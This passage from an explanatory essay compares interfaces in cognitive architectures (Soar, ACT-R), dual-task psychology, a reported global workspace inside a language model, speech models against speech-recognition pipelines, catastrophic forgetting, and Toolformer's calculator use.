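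ACT-R has a related mechanism, production compilation, which merges two rules that fire one after the other and removes any memory retrieval that connected them. After enough practice with "2 + 3", a single rule types 5 as soon as the numbers appear. The new rule starts with a low value, and ACT-R has to create it repeatedly before it displaces the original two rules. Soar can use a new rule after learning it once. Laird adds that when his group tried to match human learning closely, they had to change Soar so that it also needed repetition.

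Chunking in Soar and production compilation in ACT-R both resemble training a skill into a system, because they turn a system that relies on a module into one that has the skill itself. The interface hinders performance at first, but less with practice. But these mechanisms can remove only retrievals and reasoning inside the system, not exchanges with the outside world. A rule that included a clock reading, for example, would be wrong a minute later. A compiled rule can also go out of date if it contains a fact that later changes.

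### A timing example

An example shows how a narrow interface reduces performance. The times are illustrative, although 50 ms is the usual figure for a rule. Two tasks, A and B, start together. Each needs 100 ms of perception in its own channel (say, sight for A and hearing for B), then a 50 ms rule, a 200 ms retrieval from a memory that both tasks share, and a final 50 ms rule. Either task alone takes 400 ms.

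| Time (ms) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Perception | Perception |
| 100–150 | First rule | Waits for the rule system |
| 150–200 | Retrieval | First rule |
| 200–350 | Retrieval | Waits for memory |
| 350–400 | Final rule, done at 400 | Retrieval |
| 400–550 | | Retrieval |
| 550–600 | | Final rule, done at 600 |

B now takes 600 ms, including 50 ms waiting for the rule system and 150 ms waiting for memory. The modules still save time, since doing A and then B would take 800 ms.

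Letting the system fire two rules at once wouldn't help. B would finish its first rule at 150 ms but still wait for memory until 350 ms, so it would still end at 600 ms. A second memory would help, because B could start its retrieval at 200 ms and end at 450 ms instead of 600 ms. Widening an interface therefore speeds up the system only if that interface is the bottleneck.

Practice can shorten B's delay as much as the second memory does. If compilation merges each task's two rules and its retrieval into a single rule, either task alone takes 150 ms. When the tasks run together, A finishes at 150 ms and B at 200 ms, so B's delay falls from 200 ms to 50 ms. The delay disappears if hearing takes 50 ms longer than sight, because the two rules are then no longer needed at the same time.

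### Experiments with two tasks at once

Psychologists have long studied such delays in people. *On the Optimality of Serial and Parallel Processing* describes the usual design, in which participants perform two separate choice tasks in each trial and the signals for the two tasks come in rapid succession. A choice task might be to press one of several keys depending on where a light appears. Researchers vary the gap between the signals and measure how long each response takes. When the gap is short, the second response is nearly always late, sometimes by hundreds of milliseconds. This effect is called the psychological refractory period.

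In the timing example, each millisecond that B starts later shortens its delay by a millisecond, until the delay is gone at a gap of 200 ms. We would expect this if B is just waiting for something that A is using. According to *Brain mechanisms of serial and parallel processing during dual-task performance*, behavioural experiments have led to the proposal that perception and movement continue in parallel and only a central decision stage has to take tasks one at a time. Other dual-task studies suggest that people also can't search their memory for two separate cues at once, which supports the shared memory in the example.

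In *Serial Modules in Parallel*, Byrne and Anderson (2001) built this pattern into ACT-R by adding perceptual and motor modules to its rule system. Each module, including the rule system, does essentially one thing at a time, but the modules run in parallel. Two tasks therefore interfere when they need the same module at the same time. A good theory has to explain both the refractory period and perfect time-sharing, in which people do two tasks together as fast as they do each alone.

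The strongest evidence for time-sharing at that point came from *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, a 2001 paper that reports three experiments. After fairly modest practice, at least some participants did two tasks together virtually as well as they did each one alone. The paper argues against a permanent central bottleneck. It proposes that beginners rely on verbal descriptions of what to do, which practice turns into rules. Once people have these rules, it argues, they may be able to choose both responses at the same time.

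ACT-R offers a different explanation, in which people still use one rule at a time but practice leaves so little central work that the tasks rarely collide. Choosing between the two explanations depended on timing. In the task pairs that researchers had used, responding aloud to a sound took considerably longer than responding by hand to something seen, so the central steps might have happened at different times by luck, as they do in the example when hearing takes 50 ms longer. In 2002 Hazeltine and colleagues removed this offset by delaying the visual signal and making the visual task harder. Their participants still did both tasks at once with almost no interference. A later ACT-R model reproduced these results fairly well, even though it used only one rule at a time. If a collision delays a response by at most 50 ms and the timing varies naturally from trial to trial, the average delay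 may be too small to notice. The experiments therefore show that practice can nearly abolish the interference, at least in some people and with simple tasks, but they don't show whether the central bottleneck remains.

Some of the delay may also be strategic. *On the Optimality of Serial and Parallel Processing* reports results suggesting that participants shifted from working mostly in series towards working in parallel when experimenters made short gaps between signals more likely. A fixed limit in the brain wouldn't change with the mix of trials. People may choose to finish one task first because this is often efficient, and change their approach when it isn't.

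In 2008, Salvucci and Taatgen's *Threaded Cognition* extended the ACT-R account to multitasking in general. It treats each task as a thread, a stream of steps that uses the eyes, hands or memory as needed. All threads share the rule system, which applies one rule at a time. The theory has no manager that knows about the particular tasks and divides resources between them. It predicts which pairs of tasks will interfere from the modules they use, so two tasks that both need the eyes should interfere more than one that needs the eyes and one that needs the ears. Salvucci and Taatgen simulated tasks ranging from simple laboratory choices to driving and driver distraction. In driving, a delay can lead to failure because a car at 100 km/h travels about 5.6 metres in an additional 200 ms.

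Most earlier models of multitasking had a manager. Borst and Taatgen's *The Costs of Multitasking in Threaded Cognition* describes the alternative as limiting the individual processes so that they share resources in a plausible way. Ngo suspected that separate services would need an overseer. Threaded cognition suggests that tasks can share modules without one, but its tasks come with rules for carrying them out. It doesn't explain how a system would divide up a task that nobody had prepared it for, which was Ngo's concern.

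### What limited the architectures

Soar and ACT-R achieved quite a lot, but neither produced an agent that could do most of what people do. In 1997, Soar agents flew simulated US military aircraft in a 48-hour training exercise with active-duty personnel. ACT-R models appear in more than 700 scientific publications, and software tutors based on ACT-R have taught mathematics in thousands of American schools. But of more than a hundred systems built in Soar, the vast majority handle toy tasks or puzzles. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) warns readers to distinguish an architecture from the agents that use it, since many agents show only some of the abilities that the architecture has in theory.

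Soar agents remained specialists, as ACT-R agents did, even though Soar has no limit on working memory. This suggests that narrow interfaces were not the main reason the agents stayed specialised, since Soar should otherwise have become far more general than ACT-R. Laird does think that having no limit can make complex agents easier to develop. Soar can keep intermediate results in working memory, while ACT-R stores and retrieves them, and Soar's substates support planning in ways that are harder to achieve in ACT-R.

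Soar and ACT-R don't provide a controlled comparison of interfaces. ACT-R's designers wanted to model people, and a version much faster than people would have been a worse model, so its narrow buffers are partly deliberate. Soar's designers cared more about building capable agents. The two also differ in their rules, learning and long-term memories, and nobody can automatically convert a program for one into a program for the other. Combining Soar's operators with a small working memory would allow a proper interface comparison. Laird raises this possibility but leaves open whether complex reasoning would still be possible.

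Hand-written knowledge better explains why both systems stayed narrow. A developer normally starts a Soar agent by writing its rules and filling in its long-term memory. Chunking then makes the agent faster at what it can already work out, but it doesn't supply facts the agent has no way to obtain. An agent with no rules or facts about boiling water can reach an impasse in a kitchen and find nothing useful in the substate.

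However, the knowledge was scarce partly because of the interface between people and the system. Someone had to translate everything into exact symbols and conditions. A cook can explain in a sentence that milk boils over if nobody watches it, but a rule needs a symbol for milk, a test for its temperature and a definition of watching. The same problem arises in perception, because a camera image has to be converted into symbols or numbers in working memory before the rules can use it. Soar and ACT-R both require this translation, so comparing them can't show how much it reduced their capability. A language model avoids most of it because it learns from text that people have already written.

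### Language models as a source of knowledge for Soar

An obvious test of the explanation is to keep Soar's modules but get the knowledge from another source. Laird, James Kirk and Robert Wray have worked on connecting a language model to Soar to supply knowledge about new tasks. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to turn descriptions in ordinary language into Soar rules, a job that used to need an expert.

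A Soar agent can detect an impasse and consult a language model only then, which is a sensible time to ask for help. A language model with tools has no separate part that decides whether to make a call. If the Soar agent checks the answer and stores it in long-term memory, chunking can later turn it into a rule, and the agent needn't ask again. The agent has to store the answer first because chunking compiles retrievals from memory but not exchanges with external systems. Storing answers also makes mistakes last longer. If the agent stores a wrong answer, such as that a mug belongs in the fridge, and nobody corrects it, the agent may keep putting mugs there without asking again.

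A high success rate for the combined system would not alone show that the interface adds capability. Researchers would need to compare the system with Soar using hand-written rules and with the same language model working alone. The first comparison would show how much the new knowledge contributes, and the second would show whether Soar contributes anything. If the combination beat hand-written Soar but only equalled the language model, adding Soar would have taken extra work without improving on the language model's performance.

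### A workspace that many parts can read

Soar's working memory resembles the shared workspace in the global workspace theory of consciousness, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, trace to the psychologist Bernard Baars. In his account, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely independently. A limited amount of information enters the workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. Vision can then inform speech, movement and planning without a separate connection to each. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop a version of the theory based on neurons, think that conscious access evolved to let the processors combine for new tasks.

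A shared workspace needs far fewer connections than direct communication. Ten modules need 90 one-way channels to send messages directly to each other, but only 20 if each has one channel to the workspace and one from it. However, everything they share has to fit within the workspace's limited capacity. Anirudh Goyal and colleagues built neural networks in which specialist parts compete to write to a limited workspace, and reported that the bottleneck helped. A plausible reason is that competition makes the parts pass on only what others can use. Training determines what enters the workspace in such a network, so its success would support learned interfaces with limited capacity but would provide little evidence about buffers whose contents people define in advance.

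In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in a model that nobody had designed to have a workspace. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it has a vector for every token. The researchers looked for the parts of these vectors that represent something the model could put into words. Write h(ℓ,t) for the vector at layer ℓ and position t. They calculated how a small change in it would alter the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

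J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t), for t′ ≥ t.

Combining J(ℓ) with the step that turns the final vector into words gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. If a vector points strongly in the direction for "spider", the model is disposed to output "spider" at some point, though it may never do so. The researchers call the representations made from a few of these directions the J-space.

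The researchers then changed its contents. In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" wasn't in the prompt or the answer, but its direction became active while the model worked out the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a similar test, replacing France with China changed the model's answers about capital, language and continent together, as we would expect if several processes read the same representation. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the intended answer in 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed most often where the original concept had been only weakly active.

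Many tasks didn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but continued in fluent Spanish. The model could also break lines of text at the right width with no character count in the J-space. If someone asked for the count, it appeared there, and changing it changed the answer. This is a little like ACT-R after practice, when a familiar task no longer requires retrieving a fact through a buffer but the fact remains available for other uses.

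A broader test removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. The heaviest version of the test reduced accuracy on questions that needed two steps of unspoken reasoning from near the maximum to near zero. Summaries and translations became worse than those of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Written text seems to serve as an outside workspace, which makes a text interface more useful to a language model than the phrase "loss at the boundary" suggests.

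The J-space is a small part of the whole model. It typically has about 25 active directions, many of which describe the same idea, and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the vectors. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any one point, or one to two in a single layer. The model also did worse at multi-step arithmetic while keeping another concept active. Dehaene and Naccache call the drop moderate and think it is unclear whether the limit resembles the human one.

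The finding shows that training a system as a whole can produce a limited, shared channel inside it. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the model's initial design had no such division and that the training didn't explicitly encourage one. This makes it harder to argue that a unified system has no internal interfaces. The finding also fits Ngo's view that a system can learn its own structure. Since the J-space consists of directions for words, a learned interface may be easier for people to read than he expected.

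But Gurnee and colleagues say that their experiments provide no evidence of clearly encapsulated modules outside the J-space, and that the model has no obviously separable input processors. They didn't rule modules out. Removing the J-space also can't show that its small size is an advantage, because damaging any part that a system relies on will make it worse. To test that, someone would have to compare similar models trained with wider and narrower shared channels. The rest of the model also isn't confined to this channel as ACT-R's modules are confined to their buffers. More than nine-tenths of the variation lies outside the J-space, where later layers can still read it.

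## Speech models and the pipelines they compete with

Soar and ACT-R differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of an interface. Speech allows a better test because engineers can connect the same text model to audio input in several ways.

Suppose someone asks a voice assistant for a cheap flight, and it offers one that leaves at 5 a.m. The person groans and replies, "Oh, that's just perfect." You can tell from their tone that they don't want the flight, although the words alone suggest that they do.

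In a pipeline, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording, a text model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Only plain text crosses each interface. If a user is offered a 5 a.m. flight and says sarcastically, "Oh, that's just perfect", the text model receives only the words and may well book the flight. It might guess at the sarcasm because few people like flying that early, but by the data-processing inequality it can't recover a tone that the transcript omits. The synthesiser has a similar problem, since the text of the reply doesn't specify whether to sound apologetic.

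A second design replaces the transcript with vectors. An audio encoder converts each short stretch of sound into a vector, and a small network called an adapter converts these into vectors that the text model can process like those for ordinary tokens. Training determines what the adapter passes on, so this is a learned interface of the kind Ngo preferred. The groan can now reach the text model, but it will affect the answer only if training included cases where tone changed the right answer.

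In a third design, developers train one model on audio and text together to receive and produce both. Such a model could respond to the sarcasm in an apologetic tone. Converting the audio into tokens or vectors still loses some detail, and the same weights now have to handle both speech and text. The second and third designs overlap, because developers who use an adapter often train the text model further on speech. Researchers call both kinds speech language models, or speech models for short.

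### ChatGPT's change of design

ChatGPT moved from the first design to the third in 2024. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that the earlier voice mode was a pipeline of three models, with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the middle, and that GPT-4 "loses a lot of information" in this arrangement. It couldn't observe tone, multiple speakers or background noise, and it couldn't laugh, sing or express emotion. The average delay was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 with GPT-4. GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained end to end on text, images and audio, responded in 0.32 seconds on average.

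That is good evidence about delay, but the announcement gave no scores for the old and new systems on the same spoken questions. GPT-4o was also a new model, so any difference in its answers could have come from better training rather than from removing the transcript. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code. Adding audio evidently didn't ruin its text ability, but we can't tell whether it reduced that ability at all without a text-only GPT-4o for comparison.

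### Questions that depend on the words

A fair comparison between a speech model and a pipeline uses the same text model in both. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, paired the speech recogniser Whisper with the text model inside each of three open speech models. Ultravox contains Llama-3.1-8B, for example, so its matched pipeline was Whisper followed by Llama-3.1-8B. Three of the tasks needed only the words: sorting news stories by topic, judging whether a review was positive, and answering commonsense questions. Billa hypothesised that on these tasks the speech model and its matched pipeline would give the same answers, including the same mistakes.

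To measure agreement, Billa used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ultravox and its matched pipeline had a κ of 0.93 on news topics. If chance agreement among the four topics is 25%, they gave the same answer about 95% of the time. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic in 96% of cases, usually after transcribing the speech correctly. On the other two tasks, κ was 0.75 and 0.78.

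On the commonsense questions, a pipeline with the text model Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.3% and Ultravox scored 70.5%. When both systems used Llama, their error rates didn't differ significantly, so the gap came mostly from the choice of text model rather than from integration.

Billa concludes that many speech models effectively work as pipelines, building something like a transcript internally. This fits Ultravox better than Qwen2-Audio, whose κ with its own matched pipeline ranged from 0.54 to 0.85. Even for Ultravox, the evidence is mixed. Billa decoded words from its last layer and gave them to a second copy of Llama, which agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly on news topics (0.94) but poorly on reviews (0.14) and commonsense (0.25). Billa also removed the directions in the models' vectors that carried information about the text, and accuracy fell to about zero. Guessing among four topics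 would give 25%, so the removal had probably stopped the models from writing valid answers. The models clearly depend on those directions, but may use them for writing as well as for understanding speech.

*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) compares systems on spoken versions of six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Among three systems built from the same family of text models, the pipeline averaged 79.4%, Qwen2.5-Omni 76.7% and SALAD-7B, the paper's own model, 75.4%. The pipeline's lead over the other two is fairly small.

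The results are closer for translation. In *Hearing to Translate*, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) tested six speech models, twelve pipelines and four systems that translate speech directly without a large language model. They found the pipelines most reliable overall, but two newer speech models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, often matched or beat them. On one set of clean English recordings translated into other languages, Voxtral scored 94.7, Qwen3-Omni 94.4 and the best pipelines 93.6. On another set, the best pipeline led Qwen3-Omni by 88.9 to 87.7. These gaps are too small to mean much, since even a 2-point difference matches human judgement only about 90% of the time. The weaker speech models were far behind, with Phi-4-Multimodal scoring 71.0 on the first set.

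The pipelines also let the researchers replace the text model and see what changed. In a test of whether translations handle male and female characters equally well, the gap between the two was 26.1 for a pipeline of Whisper and Gemma3. It was −3.9 when Tower+, a text model specialised for translation, replaced Gemma3. The bias therefore came mainly from the text model, and a developer could reduce it without changing the speech recogniser.

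The two studies reached opposite results on noise. With other people's chatter as loud as the speaker, Billa's strong pipeline lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points, while the speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on reviews and commonsense. Gemini 2.0 Flash led that pipeline on clean reviews but trailed it by 5.6 points on noisy ones. Papi and colleagues found that speech models handled noise better than pipelines in translation. One possible reason is that Billa didn't test Voxtral or Qwen3-Omni. The difference in tasks may also matter, because the topic of a news story is usually still clear when the recogniser gets a few words wrong, but the same errors may spoil a translation.

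### Questions that depend on tone

A plain transcript should be least useful for judging tone. Billa tested this with 2,610 lines from the television series *Friends*, each labelled with one of seven emotions, and 690 television clips, some of them sarcastic.

| System | Emotion (%) | Sarcasm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline (Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B) | 51.8 | 60.0 |
| Ultravox | 39.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.6 | 52.8 |
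| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.2 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9 | 68.1 |

The pipeline beat all three open speech models on emotion and two of them on sarcasm, even though its text model received no information about tone. The text model could guess from the words, and "neutral" is the correct label for nearly half of the *Friends* lines, so 52% is a modest score. Gemini's result on sarcasm is the only clear success for a speech model, but Gemini is a closed model with no matched pipeline, and it may just be better at recognising sarcasm from the words alone.

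In the open models, information about tone crossed the interface but had little effect. Billa could still estimate loudness and, less accurately, pitch from the vectors in Ultravox's last layers, but removing the directions for both lowered Ultravox's accuracy on emotion by only 3.1 points. Billa attributes this to the training rather than the design, and suggests training on pairs of recordings with the same words in different tones. For example, a model couldn't tell a sincere "that's just perfect" from a sarcastic one by the words alone.

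Papi and colleagues also found pipelines better on emotional speech, but they measured translation quality, and a correct translation of the words could score well without conveying the sarcasm. Neither study tested whether systems could count the speakers or identify background sounds. A plain transcript is little use for these tasks, so a pipeline would need another module to do them.

### Why spoken questions are harder

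When a speech model answers spoken questions worse than the original text model answers typed ones, it may have lost some of its text ability during speech training, or it may have kept the ability but fail to use it on speech. Testing the speech model on typed questions separates these two causes. The table gives the average losses that Cuervo and colleagues measured, in percentage points below the original text model's score on typed questions.

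| System | Loss on typed questions | Loss on spoken questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline (Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B) | 0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| SALAD-7B | −0.9 (a gain) | 6.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 2.2 | 17.8 |
| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 13.6 | 20.1 |

The pipeline loses nothing on typed questions because its text model is unchanged. GLM-4-Voice lost much of its text ability. Qwen2-Audio kept nearly all of its own but did badly when the same questions were spoken.

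Cuervo and colleagues define these two problems in terms of the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token. Write Q for the original text model's probabilities, P for the speech model's, and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Then

forgetting = average of D(Q given text ‖ P given text)

misalignment = average of D(P given text ‖ P given the same words as speech).

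Across the trained models, misalignment alone accounted for about 75% of the variation in spoken scores. Forgetting added little to the prediction beyond misalignment, though it did predict typed scores.

A speech recogniser discards some information but passes on the rest as text, the form the language model learned from. A speech model has to learn to reason from spoken words as it does from written ones. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) reports that the gap between results on typed and spoken input depends on how closely the model's internal representations of short pieces of speech align with those of the matching words, and that improving this alignment can raise accuracy. However, similar representations may not be enough. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) finds that the gap takes different forms in different models, and that weak alignment is the problem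 in Qwen2-Audio.

Difficult reasoning widens the gap between spoken and typed results. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) found an average gap of 3.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni on common tests, but 19.7% on tests that needed more reasoning. According to *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), the loss is concentrated in logical problems that require keeping track of people or things, while spoken and typed results were comparable on many other tasks. If Ann, Ben and Carla swap books several times, a model may follow the general story but confuse who has which book. Prompting the models to reason in explicit steps improved logical reasoning by up to 24.4 points, so they already had at least some of the ability.

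*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* also describes a compromise between a transcript and a learned interface. Its model, TextPro-SLM, receives input that resembles text but also carries prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. The 7B version had an average gap of 0.7%, slightly smaller than the matching pipeline's. So the learned interface that came closest to the text model's performance on typed input was one designed to resemble text, which could partly support both Drexler's and Ngo's views.

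### Forgetting and how to limit it

A neural network uses the same weights for many abilities. When developers train a text model further on speech, they adjust those weights to reduce errors on the speech data, and nothing in the usual procedure protects the older abilities. Researchers call the resulting loss of those abilities catastrophic forgetting.

A model with a single weight w shows the problem. Suppose its error is (w − 1)² on text and (w − 3)² on speech. Training on text sets w to 1. Further training on speech alone moves w to 3, which removes the speech error but raises the text error from 0 to 4. If the developers mix the old text data back in, a remedy called replay, w settles at 2 and each error is 1. They could instead freeze w at 1 and add a second weight v that is active only for speech. With v = 2, speech uses w + v = 3, and both errors are zero.

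Real networks have billions of weights, so the tasks needn't conflict this badly, and new weights don't always solve the problem so neatly. Freezing the text model and training only the parts around it guarantees that it handles typed input as well as before. But *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Freeze-Omni, which does this, shows no forgetting on typed input and still performs much worse on speech. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) tests giving the text model more capacity for speech by adding new layers inside it and keeping the original ones frozen.

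Another common method, LoRA, restricts the changes instead of preventing them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it might train two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and add their product to the original, which means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A small change can still do a lot of damage. *Speech-IFEval* (2025), a test of whether speech models still follow instructions, reported forgetting rates of −54.90 for LTU-AS and −50.20 for SALMONN, even though both used LoRA. DeSTA2's rate was only −3.57. It had learned from replies written by its own original text model, so its speech training required little change in how it answered.

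Cuervo and colleagues used a similar idea called distillation. The original text model reads the words, the speech model receives some of them as audio, and training brings the speech model's next-token probabilities closer to the text model's. As they added data, misalignment between the two models grew with ordinary training on audiobooks and conversations but fell with distillation. This complicates Shah's prediction that integrated systems win given enough scale, because more ordinary training made the integrated system worse. SALAD then used a small amount of synthetic speech on topics where the two models still disagreed, which raised the 3B version's spoken average from 68.5% to 72.0%, compared with 73.8% for the matching pipeline.

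In the flight example, distillation gives the speech model the same target for a sincere "that's just perfect" and a sarcastic one, because the original text model receives only the words. Training the speech model to match the text model on content therefore also teaches it to ignore tone, unless developers add other examples where tone matters.

Some methods preserve a model's text ability at the expense of speech. *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* (2026) found that several conventional models kept much of their text knowledge but failed badly at speech tasks. It reports that combining weights added speech while preserving the text model's abilities. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), extra training on written reasoning improved reasoning about sound and video but made perception worse. The paper proposes following it with a smaller amount of audio-visual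 training to remedy this.

Recent large models have lost much less on typed questions than GLM-4-Voice did, by their developers' figures. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) compares the larger of its two multimodal models with a text-only counterpart on twelve tests of knowledge, instruction following, long documents, science and reasoning. The multimodal model scored lower on ten, the same on one and higher on one. Most of the losses were under 3 points, but on one test of long documents it scored 57.0 against the text model's 62.0. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports more uneven results. Its model scored 7.0 points lower on competition mathematics and 5.1 lower on coding than the text model it was built from, but 5.1 higher on long documents. These models also learned to process images, so speech may not be responsible for all of the changes. Still, if Qwen3.5-Omni's figures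 are right, a developer can now add audio to a text model with only a small loss in typed performance.

### Delay and difficult reasoning

People notice a pause of a few seconds in conversation, so a reply that is fast enough in writing may be too slow in speech. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve voice systems with leading text models on 2,931 questions. On competition mathematics, GPT-5 scored 74.8% with typed questions, while OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime scored 6.1%. On factual questions, the scores were 48.3% and 27.4%. Voice systems that began to answer within 1.5 seconds clustered around 10% overall.

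Most of that gap can't be attributed to speech, because GPT-5 and GPT-realtime are different models and the comparison was not a controlled experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that a text model can draft and revise before it answers, while a voice model has to start speaking and can't revise what it has said. Yet giving the voice systems more time to think barely helped, so time pressure isn't the whole explanation. The researchers also built a pipeline in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model turned it into speech. It beat the voice models but did much worse than GPT-5 answering in text. Part of that loss came after the reasoning was finished, when the faster model introduced inconsistencies in explaining GPT-5's work.

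*EVA-Bench* (2026) scored voice agents separately for accuracy and for the experience of talking to them. The three most accurate pipelines took more than 5 seconds on average to respond when a turn needed a tool. Two pipelines that scored higher for experience took less than 2.7 seconds but were less accurate. GPT-Realtime-1.5, a speech model, was the only system to score above 0.4 on both measures (0.47 for accuracy and 0.57 for experience).

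However, pipelines have become much faster than ChatGPT's old voice mode. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) compared two pipelines with OpenAI's newer speech model GPT-Live, playing the same recordings to all three. A tool call added between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds of delay in every system, which was more than the difference in delay between any two systems. The recordings came from a single speaker, so the result may not hold for busier conversations. Developers can also reduce the wait by starting a tool call before the user has finished speaking. In an example from *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026), a 15-second question needed a search that took about 10 seconds. Starting the search while the person was still talking cut the wait from 17 seconds to 8.

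### The interface returns in GPT-Live

GPT-Live removes one boundary found in OpenAI's earlier voice systems, but adds another. Uberti and Malkani (2026), two OpenAI engineers, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the earlier systems used a small separate model to guess when the user had finished speaking. They cut people off when it guessed too early, and replies felt slow when it guessed too late. GPT-Live has no such model in its audio path. Its voice model can listen and speak at the same time, and it also decides when to talk.

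But when a request needs deeper reasoning or a tool, the voice model passes it to a frontier model such as GPT-5.5. The voice model can keep talking while it waits, then bring the result into the conversation. OpenAI prepares the second model at the start of the call to save time. If GPT-5.5 receives only the words of a request, it doesn't receive the groan about the 5 a.m. flight. The voice model does, and could request a flight later in the day.

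Two years after replacing its pipeline, OpenAI preferred to connect its speech model to a stronger text model rather than make the speech model do everything, though this arrangement doesn't show that a single model couldn't do both jobs. One practical reason is that OpenAI can update the parts on different schedules. Willison (2026) notes that ChatGPT's previous voice mode still used a model from the GPT-4o era. With GPT-Live, OpenAI plans to replace the background text model whenever it releases a better one.

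The gap between speech models and pipelines is narrowing on translation and ordinary factual questions, and pipelines have made up much of their disadvantage in response time. Many models still reason worse in speech than in text. The newest systems need the kind of matched test for tone that Billa gave the older ones.

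## Code interpreters and proof checkers in mathematics

Training a text model on speech can damage its other skills. A calculator or code interpreter avoids part of this problem because it exchanges text with the model, so the model doesn't have to learn a new kind of input. Competition mathematics is a convenient way to test these tools because most problems have one right answer that a program can check.

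### Toolformer and the calculator

Early tool-using models mostly learned from large numbers of human examples, or worked only on tasks where engineers already knew which tool would help. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a language model, GPT-J (6.7 billion weights), produce its own examples from a large collection of web text.

Suppose the text contains the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." After a few demonstrations, the model proposes places where a tool might help, such as a calculator call for 400 / 1400 just before "29%". Software runs the call and gets 0.29. The researchers then measure whether this result helps the model predict the words that follow. They use the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual words, and keep the call only if

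min(loss with no call, loss with the call but no result) − loss with the call and its result ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that they choose for each tool. If the model gives "29%" a probability of 0.1 without the result and 0.8 with it (invented figures), the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.22. In a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", the model proposed dividing 85 by 23. That result made the next words slightly harder to predict, so any positive threshold removes the call. Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J further on the text with the surviving calls in place. A call survives only if this particular model can use the result, which is close to the idea of usable information.

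The table gives the percentage of right answers on three sets of school word problems.

| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Toolformer with tools switched off | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3, about 25 times larger | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

Tools have a large effect on the tasks they are used for. Toolformer also beat GPT-J when its tools were turned off. Schick and colleagues suspect that the many calculations and results it read while learning to use a calculator also taught it some arithmetic.

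The Toolformer researchers also tested whether the training harmed ordinary language modelling. They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. GPT-J scored 9.9 on Wikipedia articles. A copy of GPT-J trained further on the same web text without tool calls scored 10.3, and so did Toolformer, so the small loss came from the choice of text and the calls added nothing to it. The control is well designed, but the researchers had to switch the tools off to measure perplexity, so the test can't show what happens when a model has tools available that it doesn't need. Perplexity is also an average over many words, which can hide changes in particular skills. On German questions about an English paragraph, the copy without calls scored 14.9% and Toolformer with its tools off scored 11.9%. On Spanish questions, Toolformer scored 19.8% and the copy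 scored 15.7%.

Toolformer had some ability to judge when it needed a tool. On one factual test, it called a tool for 40% of the questions when it always wrote its most likely next token. It scored 44.3% on the questions it answered without a tool, compared with 34.9% on all questions when it had no tools. For the main results, the researchers made it call a tool whenever the token that starts a call was among its ten most likely next tokens. It then called a tool for 98% of the questions. This removed its judgement about when to call but raised its score on all questions from 47.8% to 53.5%, so it had been calling tools too rarely.

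### What a code interpreter lets a model reach

Toolformer could make one call per question, and its calculator did only the four basic operations. A code interpreter runs whole programs that the model writes. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) try to prove that this lets a model find solutions it couldn't reach by reasoning in text alone.
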